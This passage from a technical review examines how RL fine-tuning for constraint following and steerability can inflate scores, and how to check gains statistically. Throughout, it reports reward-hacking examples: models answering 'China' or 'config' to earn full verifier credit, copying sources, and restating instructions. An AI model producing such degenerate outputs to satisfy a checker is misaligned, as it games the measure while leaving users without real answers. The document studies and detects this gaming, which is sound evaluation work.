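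CALIF estimates the second factor with the pre-RL model, by computing the average log-probability per token of the reply given the request alone. Call this $\ell$. Before training, the pre-RL model writes two reference replies for each prompt, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. Their values, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark out a range. If $v$ is the verifier reward and $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the new reward is

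$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper limit is there because repetitive text is very predictable, so rewarding likelihood without a limit encourages repetition. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
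|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus raw likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

A bonus of 0.1 probably works alongside a verifier reward of up to 1 because GRPO scores replies relative to each other. If all eight replies to a prompt pass and four also earn the bonus, those four get a reward of 1.1 and the rest get 1.0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. This would also explain why bonuses anywhere from 0.001 to 1 improved compliance while preserving quality.

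CALIF kept only 43% of the average compliance gain, but it doesn't seem to have simply held the model back. A stronger KL penalty, which does that directly, performed worse. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, verifier-only RL left quality at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction to only 23.00%, compared with 28.78% for CALIF.

#### Prompts that flipped from fail to pass

Average quality can hide where the damage occurs. The reported gain comes from prompts that the pre-RL model failed and the post-RL model passed, and quality could fall on those while rising elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues therefore measured the change in quality separately for each kind of outcome:

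| Constraint check, before → after RL | Verifier reward | CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| Fail → pass | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Pass → pass | −1.26 | +0.01 |

With the verifier reward, quality fell by about two points on the prompts scored as improvements on the benchmark. The comparison with CALIF is imperfect because the two rewards flipped different sets of prompts, and CALIF flipped fewer and perhaps easier ones. Comparing them on the prompts that both flipped would be fairer.

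The loss of 1.26 points in the second row is harder to justify. The pre-RL model already met the constraint on those prompts, so compliance did not improve in return.

Released models show a similar pattern. In three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the version after RL satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. The cause is less certain here because that RL stage also trained on other tasks.

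### LIFT: putting the task into the reward

Goldstein and colleagues tracked reply length during the IFTrain run described earlier, whose reward is purely lexical. The median reply to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of replies were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, using no word more than four times, the model replied "China" and received the maximum score.

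The paper's own training data, LIFT-Train, consists of the document-writing prompts described earlier. Most of them have scoped constraints, which apply to a single section. For example, if a prompt asks for section 2.1 to be in French, the scoring code checks only that section for French. Following the outline accounts for 10% of the reward, and everything else, including the judged requirements for what a section must discuss, accounts for 90%.

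A reply that meets every formatting demand without being a meaningful document could earn about half the reward, so Goldstein and colleagues' claim that it earns almost nothing seems too strong. The 90% covers both demands a program can check, such as the language of a section, and demands about content, and the generator's limits allow roughly equal numbers of each. Half the reward is still much less than the full marks that "China" received.

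The model trained on LIFT-Train produced no high-scoring replies under 30 words, and its median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. These lengths aren't comparable with the IFTrain figures, because LIFT-Train tasks involve writing whole documents. Training on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain in form, also caused no collapse in length, but its topics still differed from IFTrain's. Isolating the effect of content constraints would require two training runs on the same prompts, one with those constraints in the reward and one without.

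### Five checks, cheapest first

Developers can run all but the last of these checks on the outputs that produced $G$, but the last check needs new outputs. All the checks need results from both checkpoints.

#### Length, repetition and copying

Reply length takes seconds to compute, but a gamed reward can make replies either shorter or longer. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, the verifier reward cut replies to less than a third of their original length, while the raw likelihood reward more than tripled it. The share of distinct two-token sequences, which falls as text becomes more repetitive, helps identify the second problem. It fell from 0.713 before RL to 0.177 with the likelihood reward, but was 0.698 with CALIF.

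The share of very short replies with high scores is more informative about gaming than a change in median reply length, which may just reflect RL removing needless introductions. Developers should compute this share only on requests that don't ask for brevity.

For rewriting, the equivalent check is the share of outputs that copy the source. Llama 3.1 8B copied the source fairly often before RL. Models can also copy from the instructions. When a prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, Qwen3-1.7B after RL wrote one sentence about speed and a second that only restated the emoji rule.

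#### Relevance

A relevance filter finds outputs that have nothing to do with the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that scores a reply 0 if it is unrelated to the request, 1 if it is only minimally or indirectly related, and 2 if it is clearly and directly related. Rewriting tasks need a stricter filter that compares the output with the source text, because a model can make a text easier to read by leaving out the difficult facts. Orthogonality doesn't measure these omissions, because it covers only attributes that have an axis in goal space.

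If the filter rejects more than a few outputs, developers should count them as failures rather than drop them, for the same reason as with refusals. They should also check outputs that receive the middle grade, because "China" is related to the Chinese revolution and a filter that rejects only zeros might let it through.

#### An independent judge

The judge should rate how well each reply answers the request, using a model and a prompt that had no role in training. A high score on a measure is weaker evidence once that measure has shaped the training. Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence that the prompt matters. They trained one version of Tülu 3 with a bonus from a Qwen judge that used the same prompt as their final quality rating. That version got the best quality rating, 5.43 compared with 5.23 for CALIF, but CALIF did better on the other ten measures they report.

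Judges also make mistakes, and a single accuracy figure can hide how many. Goldstein and colleagues asked people to label 305 criterion-reply pairs and compared the labels with two judge models' verdicts. Each judge got either the whole document or just the part the criterion applied to.

| Judge | Text provided | Good replies accepted | Bad replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 90% | 95% |
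| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 58% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 99% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant part | 97% | 58% |

Scoping the text helped both judges, and Gemma's F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on good and bad replies) rose from 0.54 to 0.73. But even the best combination accepted more than half of the bad replies. The researchers chose the pairs partly based on another judge's verdicts, so these rates may not hold for typical outputs.

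Errors like these make damage look smaller than it is. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of good replies and a share $b$ of bad ones, and the true share of good replies is $p$, the share it accepts is

$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

If the judge accepts 97% of good replies ($a = 0.97$) and 58% of bad ones ($b = 0.58$), a fall in good replies from 90% to 60% would lower its acceptance rate only from 93% to 81%. The team can correct for this if it measures $a$ and $b$ on labelled outputs from each checkpoint. Using the same two rates for every checkpoint could hide a decline, because RL may have increased the kind of bad reply that the judge tends to accept.

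A judge that compares two replies side by side should do so in both orders, because some judges favour whichever reply comes first. Yoon and colleagues counted a win only when both orders gave the same verdict. In 1,500 comparisons with the verifier reward, CALIF won 1,065, lost 222 and tied 213.

#### Reading the flipped cases

People reading the responses can notice tricks that nobody thought to measure. It is best to start with prompts that went from fail to pass after fine-tuning, beginning with the constraint types that gained most. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, constraints on individual words had the largest gains in compliance and the largest drops in quality.

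On a test of 300 prompts, a gain of 18 percentage points means that at least 54 prompts flipped from fail to pass, and one person can read that many in an afternoon. Reviewers should see the two replies to each prompt in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which. If they read 60 flipped cases and find no gaming, the true share of gamed cases is probably below 5%. They should also read a sample of prompts that passed both times, since quality can fall there too.

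#### Unrelated benchmarks

Finally, developers need to know whether RL damaged abilities that the steerability test doesn't cover. SteerScope, the suite that Yang and colleagues built, is a good model. It measures eleven side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, both rated by a judge model
- language understanding (SuperGLUE), knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and instruction following (IFEval)
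- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two measures of social bias (BBQ)
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (both from JailbreakBench)

For each metric, they subtract the changed model's score from the original model's score on the same prompts, or the reverse if lower is better, so that a positive number always means damage. They divide each difference by the length of the metric's scale, then average the eleven results.

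Applying the same method to the four general benchmarks from the IFBench experiment gives a mean loss of 3.9 points, but the loss was 12.2 on AlpacaEval and there was almost no change on BBH. Developers should report every metric separately because the average can mislead.

SteerScope tested 23 ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and supervised fine-tuning but not RL. Most methods had worse side effects on non-English prompts. With LoRA fine-tuning on the smaller model, the loss of relevance grew from 0.30 to 0.47 on the two-point scale, while the intended effect stayed as strong. A battery that uses only prompts like those in training could therefore understate the damage.

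An RL team would need to adapt SteerScope's suite. IFEval doesn't measure a side effect if the training used its constraints. SteerScope also uses small samples, such as 20 questions per steering target, because it averages over dozens or hundreds of targets. A team comparing only two checkpoints should run the full benchmarks. Testing several checkpoints from the same run would also show whether the damage grew faster than the gain. If it did, stopping earlier might be the best choice.

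The battery should include instruction-following tests that a judge scores against detailed criteria. On three of these tests, verifier-only RL beat the pre-RL model in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF beat it in 40. The comparisons overlap because several metrics use the same replies, but the difference is large. Verifier-only RL beat CALIF in only four of the 45, all on output format, the metric closest to the training constraints.

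### When lower quality is a fair price

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best such summary will be worse than an ordinary one, and nobody should blame the model for that. It helps to split the loss in two. Let $Q_{\text{free}}$ be the quality of the model's answer to the request without the constraint, $Q_{\text{best}}$ the quality of the best answer that meets the constraint, and $Q_{\text{post}}$ the quality of what the post-RL model wrote:

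$$Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{post}} = \underbrace{(Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{best}})}_{\text{price of the constraint}} + \underbrace{(Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{post}})}_{\text{avoidable loss}}$$

The price is fair if the user really wants the constraint. The avoidable loss is a failure.

Yoon and colleagues give examples where most of the loss in quality was clearly avoidable. One prompt asked what a piece of code does and required that no word in the answer appear more than five times. The pre-RL model met the constraint with a short explanation that the judge rated 7 out of 10. After verifier-only RL, the model replied only "config", which the judge rated 1. Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The verifier-only model listed the four names without definitions and was rated 1, while the CALIF model wrote definitions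 in the same format and was rated 6.

Developers can estimate $Q_{\text{best}}$ by sampling many replies from the pre-RL model and taking the best one that meets the constraint. A better reply may exist, so this estimate is more likely to overstate how much the constraint lowers quality than to understate it. If the pre-RL model never meets the constraint, a person or a stronger model can write the comparison reply.

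The judges who gave the quality ratings above rated replies against the request alone, without the constraint, so they marked down the alphabetical summary for strangeness that the user had asked for. Rating the replies again with the constraint included would show how much of the drop comes from this omission. In that second rating, however, judges may give credit for compliance that the verifier has already counted.

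How much quality a user would give up also depends on what the constraint is for. If a program will reject any reply in the wrong format, a thin answer in the right format is worth more than a full one in the wrong format. If the user just prefers short replies, a good answer that runs slightly over the limit is better than a poor one within it, though "config" is useless in both cases.

For strict constraints, developers should therefore report the share of replies that both pass the verifier and answer the request adequately. Suppose the pre-RL model passes on 27% of prompts, and 90% of its passing replies are adequate. The post-RL model passes on 45%, but only half of its passing replies are adequate. The pass rate rises by 18 points, while the share of replies that pass and are adequate falls from about 24% to 22.5%. As with the tolerance around a word limit, the team should decide what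 counts as adequate before seeing any outputs.

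## Deciding whether the difference exceeds the noise

A gain that has passed all the checks so far could still be due to chance. Chance affects the prompts, the outputs and the training run, and each gives a different reason to doubt the gain.

| What chance decided | Question it raises | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are in the test | Would the gain hold on other requests of the same kind? | Compare the gains on individual prompts, or resample the prompts |
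| Which outputs the models sampled | Would the same two checkpoints get the same scores again? | Sample several outputs per prompt |
| Which seed the training run used | Would the same recipe produce the gain again? | Repeat the training |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source "data noise" and the second "prediction noise". Their variances add up to the total variance of a score on a randomly drawn prompt.

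Error bars on $G$ usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the test prompts with replacement many times and recomputes $G$ for each sample. Because every recomputed $G$ uses the same post-RL model, these error bars don't include variation between training runs, and a second run might have produced a much worse model.

Rerunning the test on the same prompts doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of prompts. In an example from Wang, one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly, another answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Reruns would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the ranking.

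### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Suppose a test has 300 prompts, of which the pre-RL model passes 125 and the post-RL model 145. Forty prompts went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail. Let $d_i$ be +1 for a prompt that improved, −1 for one that got worse and 0 for the rest. The average of $d$ is the gain, 6.7 points, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{60/300 - (20/300)^2}{300}} = 0.026$$

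The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.7 to 11.7 points, so the gain is probably real for these two checkpoints.

If the team instead treats the scores as two independent samples with pass rates near 45%, the standard error is about 4.1 points. The interval then runs from −1.3 to 14.6, which includes zero, so the same data look inconclusive. Pairing helps because both models tend to pass the easy prompts and fail the hard ones, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. If the models agreed no more often than chance predicts, about 85 prompts would improve and 65 would get worse, and the paired standard error would also be 4.1.

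Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from two pass rates alone, so developers should also publish how many prompts flipped in each direction. If a paper omits those counts, readers can use a rule of thumb from Wang, based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. The paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 2.9 points here. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang cautions that it may not hold for other kinds of tests. For steering error, a team can apply the paired formula directly to the differences in error.

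### More outputs or more prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be each model's variance among outputs for the same prompt. With $K$ outputs per prompt from each model, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the 5% level requires

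$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one output per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even with unlimited outputs, the detectable difference would only fall to 6.6 points, because $\omega^2$ doesn't depend on $K$. After the first few outputs per question, adding questions helps more than adding outputs.

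Averaging helps most when the two models are closely related, as they are before and after RL. Wang describes two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software problems. With one output per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model that passes one prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at temperature 1 might always pass the first and always fail the second at temperature 0. The outputs for each prompt no longer vary, but the pass rates now differ more between prompts, and sampling more outputs per prompt can't average out that difference.

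### Many goals, few source texts

The paired formula assumes that prompts are independent, which rewriting requests usually aren't. If the post-RL model handles one news article badly, it will probably do badly on most requests about that article. With $m$ goals per source text, the variance grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences $d$ for two requests about the same text. A test with 64 texts and 16 goals for each has 1,024 requests. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so the test has about as much information as 186 independent requests, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the naive one.

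Doubling the number of goals to 32 per text doubles the number of requests to 2,048 but raises the effective number only from 186 to 199, and no number of goals could raise it above 213. Doubling the number of source texts instead would raise it to 372.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller measured how much standard errors on real benchmarks grew after accounting for clustering. They grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. That implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks about 16 questions per passage, the factor was 3.05, which implies roughly 0.5. These figures are for single models' scores. Differences between two checkpoints' scores may correlate less, because part of each text's difficulty cancels.

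When every text has the same number of goals, the team can get the right error bar by averaging the differences within each text, taking the standard deviation of the 64 averages and dividing it by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. For a bootstrap, it should resample whole texts instead of single requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with paraphrased questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Teams can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library, for paired and clustered comparisons.

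The same paper recommends a null test, which compares two sets of outputs from one model. The interval for the difference should include zero about 95% of the time. If it includes zero less often, something in the sampling or scoring is adding noise that the interval doesn't account for. But a null test won't detect a failure to allow for clusters, because the true difference between a model and itself is zero on every text.

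### Did GRPO beat DPO on IFBench?

Pyatkin and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed DPO, but part of their evidence is a small difference. Starting from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint, GRPO scored 30.6% on IFBench and DPO scored 29.3%. If each of the 300 prompts counts as one pass or fail, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, nearly three times the 1.3-point difference.

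The scores suggest that each prompt counts once. They correspond to 90 and 86 passes out of 294 prompts, and nearly all the paper's other IFBench scores also match whole numbers out of 294. The difference is therefore probably four prompts. A paired test couldn't show that this exceeds the noise. Even if GRPO passed four prompts that DPO failed and DPO passed none that GRPO failed, a split of four to nothing would occur by chance one time in eight. By Wang's rule of thumb, detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would take about 10,000 prompts.

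When both methods started from the earlier supervised checkpoint, GRPO led on IFBench by 3.4 points, which is also inconclusive. On IFEval, GRPO led by 10.0 points from the first starting point and 8.9 from the second, and with 541 prompts both leads are about four standard errors or more. The experiment therefore shows that the GRPO checkpoints were better on familiar constraints, but it doesn't show whether they were better on unseen ones. IFBench is still large enough to detect the main result, since a gain of 19.1 points is about five unpaired standard errors.

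Smaller tests are riskier still. Verma mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

### The cost of picking the best of ten

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will exceed the true pass rate by about 1.5 standard errors on average. On 300 prompts with a pass rate near 45%, that is 4.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of $r$, the excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves about 2 points. All of the excess is added to $G$, because the pre-RL model isn't chosen by its test score.

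Selection also invalidates the usual significance test. If a team compares ten checkpoints with a pre-RL model that is equally good, testing each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly different, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by ten, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.8. The 6.7-point gain in the earlier example, at 2.6 standard errors, would no longer be significant.

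*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a single statistical model for all the checkpoints. The model accounts for pairing and clusters, and it can be combined with a correction for multiple comparisons. No correction is needed if one checkpoint is chosen on the development set, because the test then involves a single comparison.

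### Training again with a different seed

*WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts a run used, their order and the outputs the model sampled. Three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint ended within 0.9 points of each other on every test.

Scores also varied fairly little between runs in other recent experiments with three seeds. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), GRPO's average over six mathematics benchmarks ranged from 49.5% to 50.2%, though its score on one 30-question competition ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. For the research agents in *DAGent* (2026), the standard deviation between runs stayed below 1.6 points.

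Sometimes the differences are much larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This was supervised training, not RL, but the 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they were trying to interpret. The error bar from the test items was only ±3.4 points. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), agents learning to click on the right place varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs. With that much noise, comparing single runs would make a true improvement of 7.7 points look like a decline 33% to 44% of the time.

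None of these experiments measured steerability, so a team can't assume that its own runs will be as stable as the GRPO runs on mathematics. It also can't infer the spread between runs from the test items. Wang found that models differing only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance predicts on one benchmark and less often on another.

#### What a second and third run can show

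Small gains are the most likely to disappear. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives rarer correct solutions more credit on competition mathematics. The table shows the variant's lead over GRPO in points.

| Training seed | Lead with one attempt | Lead with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

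The main run alone would have suggested that the variant is better with one attempt, but it does slightly worse with the other two seeds. With 256 attempts, it does better in every run.

With $R$ runs, the 95% margin around the average gain is $t \times s/\sqrt{R}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier $t$ is larger when there are fewer runs, because they give a less reliable estimate of $s$.

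| Training runs | Margin |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0 $s$ |
| 3 | ±2.5 $s$ |
| 5 | ±1.2 $s$ |
| 10 | ±0.7 $s$ |

Two runs are therefore almost useless for estimating an interval, though they can reveal a large disagreement. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) tested one method on two seeds, got p-values of 0.0007 and 0.09, and rightly treats them only as an indication of variance. With 256 attempts, the variant leads by an average of 3.4 points. The standard deviation of that lead across the three seeds is 1.05 points, which gives a margin of plus or minus 2.6 points.

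This margin covers repeated training but not the choice of prompts, since every run uses the same prompts. The two kinds of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the 300-prompt example, the gain was 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.6. If training adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the combined error for one run is 3.0, and the gain is still 2.2 standard errors. If training adds 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, the combined error is 5.1 and the gain could easily be luck.

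When comparing two training methods, it can help to use the same seeds for both. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this with GRPO and a rival method on mathematics. At the smaller model size, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point between seeds, but the rival's lead varied much less, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. A before-and-after comparison needs about half as many runs per method as a comparison of two trained models with the same spread, because only the post-RL model varies with the seed.

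Many teams don't have the compute for several full runs of every variant. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) repeats one recipe three times and uses the spread as the error margin for comparing other recipes. This is a sensible way to save compute, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For the Greek runs, the estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

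A team with only one run can still make a useful claim about the checkpoint. A company choosing which model to ship needs to know whether this post-RL model is better than this pre-RL model, and it can use the paired test to find out. The team needs more runs only if it wants to claim that the recipe works, and it should then report every run, including the failures. If a recipe fails badly a third of the time, three runs will all look fine about 30% of the time.

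### Thresholds fixed in advance

A large enough test can detect gains too small for any user to notice, so statistical significance alone is a poor target. Before training, the team should write down the smallest gain that would matter, the metric, the number of runs, and what it will conclude if the result falls short.

The RL experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos is a good example. Their supervised model reasoned in the language of the question, but when a Greek question came with an instruction to think in English, it obeyed only 44.8% of the time. They rewarded obedience with GRPO, having fixed these rules before the first update:

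- A rise of less than 5 points would count as no effect.
- A rise of at least 15 points, to at least 60%, would count as "trainable", provided that the model still obeyed the opposite instruction at least 80% of the time.
- For anything in between, they would report that the behaviour responds to the reward but missed the bar.

Obedience rose by 9.1 points to 53.9%, while a control arm with random rewards stayed at 44.1%. With 1,000 questions, the rise is about four standard errors even without pairing, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that the rise still fell short of the threshold. Without that rule, they might have claimed that RL had made the reasoning language controllable.

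Based on the three supervised runs, they had also decided to treat any accuracy change of less than 7.7 points as noise. Accuracy then rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points in the arms with real rewards, so they claimed no improvement. That rise would probably have been significant in a test of 5,156 items.

Fixed thresholds don't make up for other weaknesses in the design. Each arm had only one seed, so part of the 9.1-point gain could be luck. The training prompts also used the test instruction's exact wording, which puts the gain near the bottom of the ladder of novelty described earlier.

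Claims that RL did no harm also need a threshold, because a small test can easily miss real damage. In the main IFBench run, the GSM8K score fell by 1.1 points. With 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 1 point by Wang's rule of thumb, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.9. If the team had set a maximum acceptable loss of 2 points beforehand, this result would not show that the model stayed within it.

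## One published experiment examined from start to finish

In their two-attribute rewriting experiment, Chang and colleagues trained a model directly on steering error, and their paper gives enough detail to apply most of the checks described so far. The average steering error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.300 to 0.119 after RL. That improvement is well supported for the two checkpoints they compared, but the evidence for their claims about side effects is much weaker.

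### The design

Each training request asks the model to change either the reading difficulty or the formality of a text. According to the appendix, each of the 384 training texts has eight goals, not 16, which matches the stated total of 3,072 requests and resolves the mismatch noted earlier. The test uses 64 other texts with 16 goals each, or 1,024 requests.

The algorithm learned from the eight rewrites with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest, out of 64 sampled for each training prompt. Chang and colleagues also added a term that compares good and bad rewrites in pairs and pushes the change in their relative probability to match the difference in their rewards. A slightly better rewrite therefore becomes only slightly more likely relative to the worse one. The paper's text describes the reward as the negative steering error, but the formula for the training objective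 squares the error, which would make large misses count for more.

The test requests use the same template, attributes and scoring formulas as the training requests, so only the source texts are new, and even those may not be entirely new. The appendix describes cutting 30 chapters from novels into 2,903 excerpts, about a third of the whole collection of texts, and doesn't mention keeping excerpts from the same chapter together when splitting the collection into training and test sets. If the split ignored chapters, about 130 training texts came from those 30 chapters, and almost every novel excerpt in the test set shares a chapter with at least one training text.

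Thirty chapters seem too few for so many excerpts, so the figure may be an error. With 300 chapters, about a third of the novel excerpts in the test would still share a chapter with a training text. This overlap probably explains little of the gain, because the model sees the whole source text in the prompt. Reporting the gain separately for novels, news and Reddit posts would show whether the overlap matters.

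### The results

The table shows averages over the test requests, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.300 (0.150) | 0.986 (0.464) | 0.147 (0.328) |
| Before RL, best of 128 | 0.210 (0.168) | 0.683 (0.539) | 0.121 (0.283) |
| After RL, full reward | 0.119 (0.135) | 0.294 (0.391) | 0.160 (0.292) |
| After RL, miscalibration reward only | 0.210 (0.138) | 0.542 (0.429) | 0.366 (0.395) |
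| After RL, orthogonality reward only | 0.386 (0.248) | 1.463 (1.004) | 0.025 (0.134) |

These figures come from the version that Chang and colleagues published at the AAAI-26 conference. Their preprint gives the steering error before RL as 0.210, the same as for best-of-128. The published figure of 0.300 is more plausible, because 0.210 would mean that picking the best of 128 outputs did not reduce steering error at all, even though it cut miscalibration by almost a third.

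Both versions contain another error. The text gives the post-RL orthogonality as 0.121, which is the best-of-128 value in the table. The table's post-RL value of 0.160 is probably right, because Chang and colleagues write in the same sentence that the post-RL model lags the pre-RL model on orthogonality, where lower is better. That fits 0.160 but not 0.121. On the table's figures, RL cut miscalibration by 70% and left side effects about the same.

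In the last two rows, the reward covered only part of the steering error. The miscalibration reward did not penalize changes to the other attribute, and orthogonality more than doubled. With the orthogonality reward, side effects almost disappeared, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than the score of 1 for returning every text unchanged. This is possible because any movement along the requested axis has an orthogonality of zero, even in the wrong direction. If a user asks for difficulty to rise by 0.3 and the model lowers it by 0.15, orthogonality is 0 and miscalibration is 1.5.

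Oddly, the full reward produced much lower miscalibration (0.294) than the reward for miscalibration alone (0.542). Chang and colleagues suspect that partial rewards encourage overfitting because many different outputs earn the same reward. It is also possible that one run went badly. The reported experiments used about 24 GPU-days of training, enough for about four main runs at six GPU-days each. The table already contains three trained models, so at most one of them could have had a second run.

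### Copying and the pre-RL baseline

The pre-RL model copied the source for 135 of the 1,024 requests (13.2%), and the post-RL model never did. If each copy scored 0 on orthogonality, the pre-RL model's other 889 outputs averaged 0.169, slightly worse than the post-RL model's 0.160. The apparent rise in side effects after RL could therefore come entirely from the model no longer copying the source. A fair comparison would use the same 889 requests for both models.

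Copying also raised the pre-RL model's steering error, but can't explain the whole gain. No requested change exceeded 0.7, so even perfect rewrites of all 135 copied texts would have lowered the average error by at most about 0.09. The actual drop was 0.181, so at least half of it must come from requests where the pre-RL model attempted a rewrite.

Those attempts changed little of the text, though. Chang and colleagues compared the rewrites with their sources using BLEU, a score of shared word sequences that equals 1 for an exact copy. The pre-RL model averaged 0.864, or about 0.84 excluding copies. After RL, the average fell to 0.529. The pre-RL model's miscalibration was 0.986, so it missed the requested change by about as much as a program that returns every text untouched.

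The prompt is probably part of the reason. In the examples Chang and colleagues print from this experiment, it includes the instruction to change nothing else. The most useful missing baseline is therefore the pre-RL model with the better prompt from their four-attribute test, which dropped that instruction and listed specific edits. The gain over that baseline could be substantially smaller.

The rows before and after RL probably both used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because it is the paper's default and the paper mentions no exception for single outputs. Greedy decoding may encourage copying, since sampling even one unlikely word would break an exact copy. The best-of-128 row used temperature 1, so the improvement from 0.300 to 0.210 combines the effects of selection and a change in decoding settings, as in the four-attribute test.

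### The best-of-128 comparison

A single post-RL output had 43% lower steering error than the best of 128 pre-RL outputs, even though an oracle selected the best of the 128. Chang and colleagues write that the post-RL model "rivals" best-of-128 sampling, which understates its advantage on steering error.

But the outputs were probably too alike. The min-p cut-off described earlier removes every other token once the top token's probability exceeds 83%, and a model copying a text word by word will often give the top token a probability that high. The BLEU scores fit this explanation, since the best of 128 rewrites still averaged 0.761. Best-of-128 with these settings is therefore weak evidence of what the pre-RL model could do with freer sampling and a less restrictive prompt.

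One pass through the training prompts produces about 197,000 rewrites. If updating the weights took no compute, then after about 1,550 requests the trained model would have saved as much compute as generating those rewrites used.

The reported hardware times suggest that updating took substantial compute. A main training run took 144 GPU-hours, while best-of-128 took up to 8. If those 8 GPU-hours covered the 2,048 requests of the main four-attribute test, generating 197,000 rewrites would take about 6. The rest of the run would have gone to updates, scoring or further passes (the paper doesn't give the number of passes). On these times, the break-even point is about 37,000 requests, not 1,550. It would be somewhat lower at equal quality, because the pre-RL model would need more than 128 samples to match the post-RL model under these settings.

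### Signs of gaming

The reward and the test use the same two formulas, so the test can't show whether RL exploited them. Chang and colleagues print one example that raises this question. They asked for a much more informal version of a news article about a singer fired from a television talent show. The pre-RL model copied the article. The post-RL model wrote that the singer was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter" and "all like super angry".

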